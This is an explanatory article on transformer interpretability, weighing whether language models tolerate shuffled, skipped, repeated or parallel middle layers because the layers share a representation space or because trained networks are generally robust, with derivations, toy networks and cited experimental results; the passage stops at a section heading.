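# Why transformers tolerate reordered middle layers: shared representation space or generic robustness

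## What is layer-order tolerance, and what are the two explanations?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, is a stack of layers that run one after another. All the layers have the same architecture, but each has its own learned weights, and during training each receives only the output of the layer directly below it. Changing the order of the first or last few layers largely breaks a trained model. The middle layers, those between these sensitive ends, tolerate reordering much better, even though they too were trained in a fixed order.

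In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) shuffled layers 15 to 25 of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, without retraining it. They used a new random order at every forward pass (every run of the model on an input). Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose from 6.2 to 9.1. The model's predictions got clearly worse, but a model that guessed evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000.

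Layer-order tolerance means that a trained transformer's performance degrades gradually, rather than collapsing, when its layers run in a different order or in parallel without retraining. There are two main explanations. The shared-space explanation is that the middle layers use the same directions to represent the same content, so a layer can work with a vector from an unfamiliar depth. The robustness explanation is that trained networks tolerate many kinds of disturbance, including reordered layers, regardless of how their layers represent content.

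### The residual stream

Inside the model, each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) has a running vector called the residual stream. A layer takes this vector $x$ and adds an update to it:

$$f(x) = x + g(x)$$

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, write every layer this way, where $g(x)$ is everything the layer adds. The attention sublayer $A$ brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP sublayer $F$ (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms each position separately. In Llama 2 the two sublayers run in sequence, so $g(x) = A(x) + F(x + A(x))$.

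Stacking $L$ layers on an initial embedding $x_0$ gives

$$x_L = x_0 + g_1(x_0) + g_2(x_1) + \dots + g_L(x_{L-1}).$$

The order in which updates are added doesn't affect their sum, but reordering the layers changes the input that each $g$ receives. If every layer produced the same update regardless of what the others had added, shuffling the layers would not change the output.

Most current models, including Llama 2, also use pre-normalisation, which rescales the input to each sublayer to a standard size but leaves the residual stream itself unscaled. BERT, an older text-encoding model used in some of the experiments, normalises after the addition instead, so the plain sum above does not hold for it. Pre-normalisation helps a displaced layer somewhat, because the layer's input is roughly the usual size even where the residual stream is larger or smaller in magnitude. But it does not make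 the positions equivalent, because the normalisation also has weights that each layer learned on its own distribution of inputs. When Calvo González and colleagues ran two layers side by side, averaging the normalisation weights of the two MLP sublayers gave better perplexity than keeping them separate.

### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

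$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 6.2 means the model gives the right token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 16%, and 9.1 means about 11%. Perplexity is calculated on real text and does not directly compare the altered model with the original, so two models can have the same perplexity and still assign different probabilities to particular tokens.

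For a direct comparison, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, record two other quantities. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's output distribution $q$ lies from the original's distribution $p$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. Top-1 agreement is the fraction of positions at which both models rank the same token first.

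KL divergence and agreement on the top token can rank altered models differently. Suppose the original model gives 60% to one token and 40% to another. An altered model that gives them 40% and 60% has a KL divergence of only 0.08 (with natural logarithms), but its top choice has changed. Another that gives them 95% and 5% has a KL divergence of 0.56 but keeps the original top choice.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) relies mostly on benchmark scores. For Llama 2, the scores are rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the intact model. Benchmark scores are closer to what a user would notice, but they can stay much the same even when the underlying probabilities change a good deal.

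### The interventions

Take a toy model with six layers, in which layers 2 to 5 are the middle. The interventions look like this:

```
original             1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6
skip                 1 → 2 → 4 → 5 → 6
interchange          1 → 2 → 4 → 3 → 5 → 6
shuffle              1 → 4 → 2 → 5 → 3 → 6
reverse              1 → 5 → 4 → 3 → 2 → 6
parallel, summed     1 → [2 | 3 | 4 | 5] → add the updates → 6
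parallel, averaged   1 → [2 | 3 | 4 | 5] → average the outputs → 6
replacement          1 → 2 → 3 → 3 → 5 → 6
```

Skipping a layer removes its update, so the next layer receives the skipped layer's input instead. Interchange, shuffling and reversal keep every layer and change only the layers' inputs. In the two parallel versions, all the middle layers receive the output of layer 1, so no middle layer's input includes another's update.

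It helps to write this out for two neighbouring layers, $i$ followed by $j$. Run in order, they produce

$$x + g_i(x) + g_j(x + g_i(x)).$$

Run in parallel with summed updates, which is the version Calvo González and colleagues use, they produce

$$x + g_i(x) + g_j(x).$$

The difference is exactly the quantity that Kim and Lim isolate:

$$\delta_{ij}(x) = g_j(x + g_i(x)) - g_j(x)$$

The term $\delta_{ij}(x)$ is the change that layer $i$'s update causes in what layer $j$ then writes. Swapping the two layers produces a different error, $\delta_{ij}(x) - \delta_{ji}(x)$, which is the original output minus the swapped output. Here $\delta_{ji}(x)$ is layer $i$'s response to layer $j$. Two layers can therefore depend strongly on each other and still be swapped with little change to the output, provided that the two responses are similar.

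Averaging is harsher than summing. The average of $n$ outputs is

$$x + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x),$$

so with ten parallel layers the residual stream receives only a tenth of the summed updates. Sun and colleagues average. A poor score in their parallel condition may come from missing inputs, from shrunken updates or from both, and one cannot compare it directly with the results for summed updates.

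*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes replacement from interchange. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so one layer runs twice and the other is gone. This tests whether one layer can substitute for the other. Interchange swaps two layers to test whether their order matters. For replacement, Garcia computes the average KL divergence in both directions (layer $i$ over layer $j$, and layer $j$ over layer $i$) and keeps the larger value. Interchange is symmetric, so it needs only one measurement.

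A rough calculation shows why replacement and interchange can do different amounts of damage. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of a layer's update, the matrix that describes how strongly the update responds to small changes in the input. Under simplifying assumptions, Garcia finds that replacement disturbs the residual stream by an amount on the order of $\|g\|$, the size of an update, while interchange disturbs it by about $\|J\| \cdot \|g\|$. If layers respond only weakly to small changes, interchange will disturb the stream very little, even between layers that do entirely different work. Sun and colleagues test an extreme form of replacement, in which copies of the centre layer replace a whole stretch of middle layers. A bad result in that test is not evidence against a shared representation space, since layers can use the same representation while computing different functions.

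### The shared-space explanation

Sun and colleagues explain the idea with an assembly line of painters. Each painter either adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on unchanged. One specialises in birds and another in wheels. Because they all understand paintings in the same way, each can work on a canvas from an unexpected colleague. The painters could also change places, or all paint at once, and the result would be worse but not ruined. Sun and colleagues offer the analogy as a tool for thinking, not as a rigorous theory.

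Residual connections give a reason to take the shared-space explanation seriously. In a plain multilayer perceptron, which lacks them, you can relabel the units of a single hidden layer and adjust the weights on either side without changing the network's function, so there is no reason for unit 5 in one layer to represent the same thing as unit 5 in the next. Residual connections remove that freedom because each layer adds its update to the vector it received. A direction written at layer 8 is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. This makes a shared representation space natural but doesn't guarantee one, since layers can rewrite the same content in new directions and erase the old version.

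"The layers share a space" can mean several things, and it's useful to separate three grades of the claim.

- **Grade (a): the layers use the same coordinates.** If some direction encodes "the subject is plural" after layer 12, the same direction encodes it after layer 18. This is a claim about the vectors, and it leaves open what any layer does with them.
- **Grade (b): a layer can process a state from another depth.** Give layer 18 the output of layer 12, and the update that it computes still improves the prediction. This asks for more than common coordinates, because layer 18 might rely on content that layers 13 to 17 have not yet supplied.
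- **Grade (c): layers use what the others wrote.** Layer 18's update depends on what layer 17 added, and in a way that helps.

Grade (b) can hold with very little of grade (c). If each middle layer works mainly from information that the early layers put in place, and hardly responds to its neighbours, the middle layers can run in nearly any order. Calvo González and colleagues lean towards a similar view. They interpret the success of shuffling as several layers working at the same level of abstraction, with loose dependencies between them. A great deal of grade (c), however, should make order matter more, because if layer 18 uses something that layer 17 computes, running layer 18 first means it runs without that input.

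Kim and Lim's $\delta_{ij}$ quantifies the dependence. In seven trained models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, they find that for neighbouring layers its size averages 0.52 to 0.80 times the size of the later layer's actual update. (This is a ratio of lengths and can exceed 1, so it is not the share of the update that the earlier layer explains.) The averages cover the whole depth of each model, so they don't show how loosely the middle layers in particular depend on each other, but they are evidence against treating trained layers in general as independent. A large $\delta_{ij}$ alone is also not enough for grade (c), because a layer's response to a changed input may not be useful.

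Sun and colleagues conclude that "the middle layers seem to share a common representation space." Their main evidence comes from skipping layers and swapping neighbouring layers in Llama 2 7B. They reason that if layer 6 still works when it receives layer 4's output instead of layer 5's, both outputs must be in a form that layer 6 can process. This tests grade (b). They support it with similarity scores between the layers' vectors, which bear more on grade (a).

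The weak point of this argument is its inference from tolerance to a shared space, which holds only if tolerance has no other likely cause. The same paper leaves a full explanation of the robustness to future work. It offers the hypothesis that layers need residual connections during training to share a representation, and proposes repeating the interventions on models without those connections.

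### The robustness explanation

The robustness explanation makes no claim about the code that the layers use. It has three parts, and each can hold without the others.

Redundancy means that several components supply the same useful information, so losing one does little harm. For example, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports that some openly available models lost little accuracy on question-answering benchmarks until the researchers had removed a large fraction of the layers, up to half. The researchers fine-tuned the models slightly after removing layers to repair the damage, so this is not tolerance in the strict sense. The result is also about deleting layers rather than reordering them, and a network could have many spare layers and still be sensitive to the order of the ones that remain.

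In self-repair, later components change their output after a disturbance in a way that offsets part of its effect. Suppose that layer 10 normally adds 2 points to the score of the correct next token, and that the later layers together add 3. If removing layer 10 causes the later layers to add 4, the score drops by 1 instead of 2. With redundancy alone, the later layers would still add 3, and the loss would be small only if layer 10 had contributed little that was not already available elsewhere.

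If an intervention changes the residual stream only slightly, and the rest of the network doesn't amplify the change, the output will stay close to the original even without spare copies or compensation. Reordering may be such an intervention, because all the layers still run and most of the sum of their outputs is preserved.

We can't assume this of every network. Garcia reports that the deeper layers of Pythia-410M, a small research model from EleutherAI, can amplify a disturbance as it travels upward. The direction of the disturbance also matters. For groups of two to six adjacent layers, Kim and Lim subtracted the jointly computed part of the update from the residual stream, then compared the effect with subtracting a random vector of the same length at the same place. Subtracting the joint part raised perplexity more in all 35 combinations of model and group size, and in the largest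 models the gap exceeded a factor of 100. So a network may tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to a change of the same size in what its layers compute together. The result also supports grade (c), because it shows that the joint computation is useful.

Lad and colleagues base their version of the robustness explanation mostly on redundancy. They hypothesise that robustness to deleting and swapping layers comes partly from the residual architecture, which lets training build "shallow sub-networks that can operate in parallel". On this view, several paths through the model contribute to the same prediction, so it survives damage to any one of them. They call this ensembling, by analogy with combining the votes of several models. The idea goes back to work by Veit and colleagues on image networks.

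### Can both be right?

The two explanations can both be partly true, and they partly depend on each other. A language model applies a single decoder to the last residual stream. If two layers both push towards the same next token, and the decoder picks up both contributions directly, the layers must write in directions that the decoder treats alike. Some redundancy therefore requires a little common code. Self-repair also requires a later layer to respond usefully to the altered state, which is a limited form of grade (b). The disagreement is about how far the sharing extends beyond this minimum and how much of the tolerance it explains.

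Which explanation is right matters to anyone who interprets features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable content. Researchers often look for features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors at one layer. If the middle layers share coordinates, a probe from layer 10 should still work at layer 15, and a feature can keep the same meaning across those layers. If tolerance comes from redundancy or self-repair, a successful shuffle is not evidence that probes or features carry over between layers, and researchers have to check each layer separately.

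Two recent probing results favour grade (a) within a limited band of layers, for the content that the probes targeted. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) studies Greek sentences with ordinary and scrambled word order. Probes from any one of roughly layers 5 to 19 worked above chance on a wide range of other layers, but probes from layers 20 to 31 failed on early layers. On the early layers where this effect was clearest, they labelled 99.3% of the scrambled sentences and 98.0% of the ordinary ones as ordinary. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) finds a similar boundary in a model that solves digit puzzles. Probes from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly among those layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 did not transfer to any later layer. Neither paper shows that a layer inside the band could do its own work on another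 layer's input.

The choice also affects how to interpret deletion experiments. If removing layer 17 barely changes the output, the layer may have contributed little, another layer may have supplied the same information all along (redundancy), or later layers may have started compensating once it was removed (self-repair).

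## What would each explanation predict?

Both explanations fit the finding that reordering the middle layers does limited damage. To help distinguish them, we can work out what that damage consists of, which requires only two layers.

### The two-layer case

In their trained order, layers 1 and 2 turn the residual stream $x$ into $x + g_1(x) + g_2(x + g_1(x))$. Running them in parallel with summed updates loses $\delta_{12}$, layer 2's response to what layer 1 wrote, and nothing else. To first order,

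$$\delta_{12}(x) \approx J_2\, g_1,$$

where $J_2$ is the Jacobian of $g_2$ at $x$, and $g_1$ is short for $g_1(x)$. This approximation treats layer 2 as responding in strict proportion to any change in its input.

For interchange, the error is

$$\delta_{12}(x) - \delta_{21}(x) \approx J_2\, g_1 - J_1\, g_2.$$

Layer 2 now runs before layer 1 and can't respond to its update, which accounts for the $J_2 g_1$ term. The $J_1 g_2$ term is layer 1's response to layer 2's update, which was never in its input during training. The difference between applying two operations in one order and in the reverse order is called a commutator. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) computes commutators between a transformer's modules to find the pairs whose order matters.

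Deleting layer 1 leaves $x + g_2(x)$, so the error is $g_1 + J_2 g_1$, which is layer 1's whole update plus layer 2's response to it. (*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) counts the residual connection as part of the layer, so its layer Jacobian is $I + J_2$ in this notation.) Reordering errors contain only responses, so if layers respond weakly to one another, reordering will usually disturb the stream less than deletion does, however the layers represent information.

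The response $J_2 g_1$ can affect parts of layer 1's update differently. Suppose layer 1 writes along a direction $v$, and $J_2 v = \lambda v$. With $\lambda = 0$, layer 2 adds nothing in response. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it adds half as much again, and with $\lambda = -1$ it erases what layer 1 wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, where the second update partly opposes the first. Using a symmetrised version of the Jacobian, they calculated $\lambda$ for the fifty directions in which the earlier update was strongest, which account for a little over 15% of its variance. The values clustered around $-1$ and $0.5$. For neighbours without this opposition, they clustered around 0. Running an opposing pair in parallel would therefore leave material in the stream that the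 later layer normally removes.

The response has length at most $\|J_2\| \cdot \|g_1\|$, where $\|J_2\|$ is the most that the Jacobian stretches any direction. Garcia estimated the Jacobian norms in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They averaged 0.75 to 0.92 in layers 14 to 20, but 1.06 to 1.47 in layers 4 to 11, the layers that tolerate replacement best. In Pythia-410M, no layer averaged below 1, and the last layer averaged about 12. These are worst-case figures, and the next layer may hardly respond to the direction of an actual update, but they are too large for us to assume that responses are weak.

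Garcia describes two other ways for the interchange error to be small. The layers may compute nearly the same update, so that both the updates and the Jacobians match and the error cancels. Or the layers may differ but their responses happen to match. For example, suppose the stream holds a single number $s$. Layer 1 doubles it by adding $s$, and layer 2 triples it by adding $2s$. Starting from 1, either order gives 6, but running the layers in parallel gives $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. Each layer depends heavily on the other, yet none of this dependence shows up in the interchange error. Running the layers in parallel and summing their updates is therefore the better test of whether they use each other's output.

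Normalisation also affects how much a sublayer's output changes in response to an earlier update. As Patrawala and colleagues point out, the output of a normalised sublayer doesn't depend on the length of the residual stream. If an update only makes the stream longer, the next sublayer's output doesn't change. If the stream doubles in length while the update stays the same size, the update turns the stream's direction about half as much, so the response roughly halves. In a model where the stream grows faster than the updates do, later layers would therefore become easier to reorder even without a shared representation space or redundant copies.

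The same expansion works for a longer block. To first order, the reordering error is

$$\sum_{\text{inverted pairs } i<j} \left(J_j\, g_i - J_i\, g_j\right),$$

where every term uses the block's input $x$, and the sum runs over the pairs of layers that have changed their relative order. Swapping two neighbours inverts one pair. Reversing ten layers inverts all 45 pairs, and a random shuffle inverts 22.5 on average. If the individual terms are small, the damage builds up gradually as more pairs change places. Gradual degradation therefore follows from small terms, whatever makes them small, and doesn't favour either explanation on its own.

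### When the approximation fails

Patrawala and colleagues tested how well the Jacobian predicts a layer's response in Llama 3.1 8B. They scaled the preceding layer's update up or down and compared the predicted change in the response with the actual change. When they changed the update by less than a tenth, the error was around 5% of the actual change. They tested changes of up to half the update, but running the layers in parallel removes all of it from the later layer's input, so the approximation is least certain at the size of change that matters for reordering experiments. An experimenter can avoid this problem by running the layer with and without the update and measuring the exact difference.

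The approximation fails worst when a layer has a threshold. Suppose layer 2 writes 1 to its output if $b$ exceeds 0.5 and otherwise writes nothing. The stream starts with $b = 0$, and layer 1 raises it to 1. A tiny change in $b$ has no effect on layer 2, so $J_2 = 0$ and the approximation predicts no error, but the actual error from running the layers in parallel is 1. MLP units can switch on similarly, and attention can shift its weight from one token to another when its input changes enough.

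The sum over pairs is also less reliable for long blocks, because it leaves out chains such as layer 3 responding to layer 2's response to layer 1, which has the form $J_3 J_2 g_1$. Such chains need at least three layers. A block of ten layers has many of them, and they can add up even when each response is modest.

The robustness explanation often describes a transformer as an ensemble of parallel paths from input to output, but paths that share a non-linear layer interact there, so damage to one path can change what the others compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits simplified transformers, which have attention but no MLPs, into something like separate paths whose outputs add up. *the residual expansion*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, tried to extend the idea to full transformers. A commenter objected that the sum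 is wrong because a non-linear layer's output for $u + v$ is not its output for $u$ plus its output for $v$, and the post's author accepted the objection.

### Three toy networks

In the networks below, the residual stream is a short list of numbers, and each layer copies one number onto another. The layers of toys A, B and C are linear, so the first-order expressions are exact for those layers. Toy C has two layers and a non-linear readout.

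- **Toy A.** The stream is $(a, b, c, d)$. Layer 1 adds $a$ to $b$, and layer 2 adds $c$ to $d$.
- **Toy B.** The stream is $(a, b, c)$. Layer 1 adds $a$ to $b$, and layer 2 adds $b$ to $c$.
- **Toy C.** The stream is $(q, s, t)$. Layer 1 adds $q$ to $s$, layer 2 adds $q$ to $t$, and the readout takes the larger of $s$ and $t$.

| Toy | Start | Trained order | Swapped | Parallel, summed | Layer 1 deleted |
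|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1), readout 1 | (1, 1, 1), readout 1 | (1, 1, 1), readout 1 | (1, 0, 1), readout 1 |

In toy A, layer 1 changes only $b$ and layer 2 reads only $c$, so $J_2 g_1 = 0$. Layer 1 doesn't read what layer 2 writes either, so $J_1 g_2 = 0$ and the order makes no difference. If $a$ and $c$ both encode that a sentence's subject is plural, the two layers read the same content from different directions. This is the opposite of a common code, and the order still makes no difference. Deleting layer 1 does damage the output, because nothing else fills in $b$.

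Real attention heads have room to work like this. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often operates on only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. They describe the link between two layers by their virtual weights, the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights. In toy A this product is zero in both directions. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) explains that groups of heads in separate subspaces don't interfere with each other, but also can't pass anything to each other. In a shared subspace every pair can connect, which creates unwanted connections as well as useful ones.

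Unlike the layers in toy A, those in toy B share a representation, because layer 1 writes to $b$ and layer 2 reads from it. If layer 2 runs first, $b$ is still empty, so layer 2 writes nothing to $c$. Here $J_2 g_1 = (0, 0, 1)$ and $J_1 g_2 = 0$, so swapping the layers removes the whole answer in $c$, just as deleting layer 2 would. Sun and colleagues imagine something similar for their painters, one of whom is more likely to add wheels after seeing the body of a car.

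Sun and colleagues propose looping a parallel block, feeding its output back in, to test whether its layers need each other's contributions. Toy B shows why this might work. On a second pass, layer 2 reads 1 from $b$ and fills in $c$, although $b$ ends up at 2. But they average the parallel outputs, which spoils the test because looping can then help even when the layers don't need each other. In toy A, whose layers are independent, an averaged pass writes only 0.5 to $b$ and to $d$, and a second pass brings both up to the correct value of 1.

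Toy B collapses when its layers are swapped, but it tolerates the swap if it starts from $(0.1, 0.9, 0)$, as if earlier layers had already written most of $b$. In the trained order, layer 1 raises $b$ to 1.0 and layer 2 copies 1.0 to $c$. After a swap, layer 2 copies 0.9 instead, so the answer is slightly weak but still right. According to the shared-space explanation, transformers tolerate reordering because a displaced layer's input still contains most of the content it uses, in directions it can read. Tolerance here depends on both the common code and the fact that the layer's immediate neighbour supplies only a tenth of the content.

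Toy C is a simple case of redundancy, because either layer alone is enough to produce the answer. The readout stays at 1 if the layers are swapped or if either one is deleted, and drops to 0 if both are deleted. The two layers write the answer in different directions, so they don't need to share a code with each other, but the readout has to decode both.

The toys bear on grade (c), the claim that layers use what other layers wrote. If running a block in parallel changed nothing on any input, each layer in it would write the same update whether or not its neighbours had run. That would rule out grade (c) inside the block, though layers could still use what came from before it. The closer the parallel error is to zero, the less the layers in the block can be communicating. Exact order-independence therefore counts against strong communication between layers, even though it may at first look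 like the best evidence that they can use each other's output.

The toys also show that a common code is neither necessary nor sufficient for tolerance. Toys A and C tolerate reordering without a common code, while toy B has one and fails. If a shuffle leaves the output almost unchanged, the model could resemble toy A, toy C or the milder version of toy B, and its weights can narrow this down. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) scores all the writer–reader pairs in a model, billions of candidate connections, from the geometry of the weight matrices alone. Such a map shows where one component could read another, but whether it does so on a given text depends on what the components write.

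### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The first test compares reordering layers with skipping them. Sun and colleagues reason that if reordering does less damage, the displaced layers must still be contributing. That seems right, but a layer can contribute without sharing a representation space with its neighbours. Toy A also passes this test, as would any block whose layers depend little on each other's outputs. Less damage from reordering is evidence against pure redundancy of the kind in toy C, where skipping a layer should also do almost no damage. If reordering did more damage than skipping, displaced layers would be writing harmful updates, and the shared-space explanation would be hard to defend.

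A closer test compares a displaced layer's update with its normal one. Nearly identical updates fit both explanations, since a layer that ignores its neighbours will produce them whatever representation the layers use. A changed update is more informative. The shared-space explanation predicts that it will still suit the new input, as when layer 2 writes 0.9 instead of 1.0, while the robustness explanation allows it to be useless, provided that the rest of the network can tolerate it. An experimenter would therefore have to check whether the changed update still improves the prediction, not just measure its angle to the normal update.

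We can also compare reordering with a random disturbance of the same size. To do this, we measure how far reordering moves the residual stream at the end of the block, then add a random vector of that length to the intact model at the same point. If the network tolerates disturbances of all kinds, the two should do similar damage. If the layers share a representation space, reordering should do less damage, because much of its error is the right content at the wrong strength, whereas a random vector adds content that doesn't belong.

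A fair comparison needs a random vector drawn from the directions that the layers use. Patrawala and colleagues find that in layers 4 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions' worth of directions account for 80% of the variance in a layer's updates. A fully random vector has only about 12 to 20% of its squared length in those directions on average. Most of it lies in directions where the layers write little, so it may do little damage simply because later layers don't read it. If reordering still did more damage than a vector drawn from the directions in use, generic robustness could not explain the tolerance, and the reordering error would have to be small to begin with.

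Stitching tests the code more directly. If the middle layers share a space, a vector from layer 10 should work unchanged at layer 15, and a fitted map between them should add little. If the content is present in another code, direct stitching should fail but a fitted map should make it work. However, a fitted map can also replace missing computation. For example, layer 10 might leave the plural marker in $b$, and layers 11 to 14 might move it to $c$, where layer 15 reads it. A map that copies $b$ to $c$ would make the stitch work by doing what layers 11 to 14 normally do, so the benefit of fitting reflects missing computation as well as a change of code. Direct stitching over a short distance is also much like skipping a few layers, which a robust network would tolerate even without a shared space.

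Direct stitching is a sensible test only within one model. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) finds the same kind of constraint for permutations. Because residual connections link all the layers, the same reordering of the stream's coordinates must apply to every weight matrix attached to it. Two separately trained models may therefore differ by a rotation even if they represent everything alike, and direct stitching between them would fail. Within one model, any difference in representation between depths comes from the layers rewriting the content.

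A single decoder that works at every middle depth would support common coordinates, but only for the information it decodes. Redundancy also requires the layers to share a little code for the next token, so both explanations partly predict that such a decoder could read next-token predictions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and the output decoder mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, so a next-token decoder may miss most of what the layers exchange. Content also stays in the stream until some layer cancels it, so a decoder can still read content at layer 20 that no layer has used since layer 12.

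Self-repair distinctively predicts that later layers will compensate for disruptions. But the two-layer case shows that the same response that softens a deletion can cause an error when the order changes. Suppose that layer 1 adds 2 points to the correct token's score, and layer 2 adds 3 points minus half of whatever layer 1 wrote. The normal total is $2 + 2 = 4$. Without layer 1 it is 3, so layer 2 has made up half of the loss. Running the layers in parallel or interchanging them gives $2 + 3 = 5$, an error as large as the one from deletion. Patrawala and colleagues observe a similar response in real models, where layers that oppose the previous layer's update oppose it more strongly when the researchers scale that update up. For self-repair to explain why reordering does so little damage, the layers after the reordered block generally have to offset the errors in its order.

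In the table, "shared" marks results that both explanations predict or readily allow.

| Comparison | Shared-space explanation | Robustness explanation | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering against skipping the same layers | Reordering does less damage, because displaced layers still do useful work | Reordering does less damage if responses are weak; with strong redundancy, both do little | Shared: reordering is milder. Harmless skipping points to redundancy |
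| A displaced layer's update against its normal one | The update stays similar, or changes in a way that suits the new input | The update may stay similar, or become useless without much harm to the output | Shared: a similar update. A changed update separates them, depending on whether it is still useful |
| Reordering against a random disturbance of equal size, in directions the layers use | Reordering does less damage | Both do similar damage | Not shared |
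| Direct against fitted stitching | Direct stitching works nearly as well, even over long distances within the middle | No prediction about the code; short direct stitches may work because the network tolerates skipping | Shared: success over short distances. Long distances are the better test |
| One decoder across depths | One decoder works throughout the middle, for many kinds of content | Only some common code for the next-token prediction is necessary | Shared: partial success with next-token predictions. Other content separates them |
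| Compensation by later layers | Possible, but not necessary | Self-repair requires it; redundancy does not | Not shared as a requirement. Its absence rules out self-repair, but not redundancy |

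## What happens when middle layers are shuffled, run in parallel, skipped or repeated?

In 2024, two groups of researchers found that moving a middle layer of a trained language model to the wrong place usually does less damage than removing it. Lad and colleagues deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues rearranged whole stretches of layers, mostly in Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large.

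### Swapping or deleting one layer

Lad and colleagues tested each altered model on a million tokens of text. When the changes were away from the ends of the network, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 predictions, and models with more layers kept more of them. The models were far more sensitive to changes at the ends. Deleting or moving the first layer made a model spread its probability across many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

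Lad and colleagues found that in the middle of every model, swapping two adjacent layers did less damage than deleting one of them. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, while deleting layer 3 gives 1, 2, 4, 5. These versions differ only in whether layer 3 runs. When it does, its input already contains layer 4's update. The swap gave a lower KL divergence from the original model than the deletion did. If the moved layer's update had been meaningless in its new position, leaving it out should have given the lower divergence.

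So the displaced layer's update is useful, but the comparison doesn't show why. A layer's update consists of its average over many texts plus a part that varies with the text, and deleting the layer removes both. Later layers were trained on a stream that included the average, so a displaced layer could do better than deletion just by supplying it, even if it processed its input poorly. Replacing the layer's update with its average would be one way to test this, but Lad and colleagues deleted layers outright to keep the deletions consistent with the swaps. Their result therefore fits grade (b), the claim that a layer can process a state from another depth, but doesn't establish it.

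### Rearranging a whole stretch

Sun and colleagues chose a stretch of layers around the centre of the model and widened it step by step, while the layers on either side ran as usual. For random order, they averaged the scores of ten different shuffles. They tested Llama 2 on five benchmarks: ARC (science exam questions), HellaSwag (commonsense), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), GSM8K (maths word problems) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). On the median of the rescaled scores, the interventions ranked like this, from least to most damage:

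1. Run the layers in parallel, average their outputs, and feed the result back in so that the block runs three times.
2. Run the layers in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them in parallel once and average their outputs.
5. Skip them.
6. Replace all of them with copies of the centre layer.

Models performed better with a stretch of middle layers reversed than with it skipped. This extends the finding for single swaps, because every layer in a reversed stretch receives updates from the layers that normally follow it there instead of those that normally precede it. The result also counts against pure redundancy, under which skipping the stretch would do almost no damage.

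Sun and colleagues suggest that random order works better than reversal because any shuffle keeps at least as much of the original order as reversal, which puts every pair of layers in the wrong order. This fits the earlier sum over inverted pairs.

The pattern was nearly the same in Mistral 7B, whose architecture is similar to Llama 2's. Skipping layers also gave similar curves for the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 when Sun and colleagues plotted scores against the share of layers skipped.

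The BERT results are harder to interpret because the standard evaluation fine-tunes BERT on each task. This gives the rearranged layers a chance to adapt, so the scores don't measure tolerance without retraining. Sun and colleagues therefore added a version that froze BERT and trained only an extra output layer. Even then, the looped parallel version sometimes scored higher than intact BERT. Because a new output layer can learn to decode whatever the altered network produces, this shows that the information survived but doesn't show whether it stayed in the form BERT's original decoder would need.

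### Why is repeating a layer worse than skipping it?

Replacing middle layers with copies of the centre layer did the most damage, which is a problem for the broadest form of the robustness explanation. A network that absorbed every kind of disturbance would cope with wrong updates about as well as with missing ones. Llama 2 coped worse with wrong updates, and its scores quickly fell to the level of guessing as copies replaced more layers.

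Sun and colleagues suggest that repeating one middle layer pushes the residual stream out of the shared representation space. When they compared the vectors at different depths, skipping layers preserved the usual pattern, but repeating a layer made the vectors drift apart. The variance also rose sharply in the last two layers.

Repetition may simply cause a bigger disturbance, though. Take ten layers whose updates all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Skipping all ten leaves out a vector of length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. Running the centre layer ten times leaves out the nine other updates and also adds the centre layer's update nine extra times. If that layer writes the same thing every time, the error has length

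$$\sqrt{9^2 + 9} \approx 9.5,$$

which is three times as large. Real layers change their updates as the stream changes, so this is only a rough guide, but the drift that Sun and colleagues observed is what we would expect if the copies kept pushing in similar directions.

A network could therefore absorb many kinds of small disturbance and still fail this test. To find out whether repetition does more damage than other disturbances of the same size, an experimenter would have to compare it with a skip or a random vector of equal length, which the ranking doesn't do.

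### Averaging shrinks the updates

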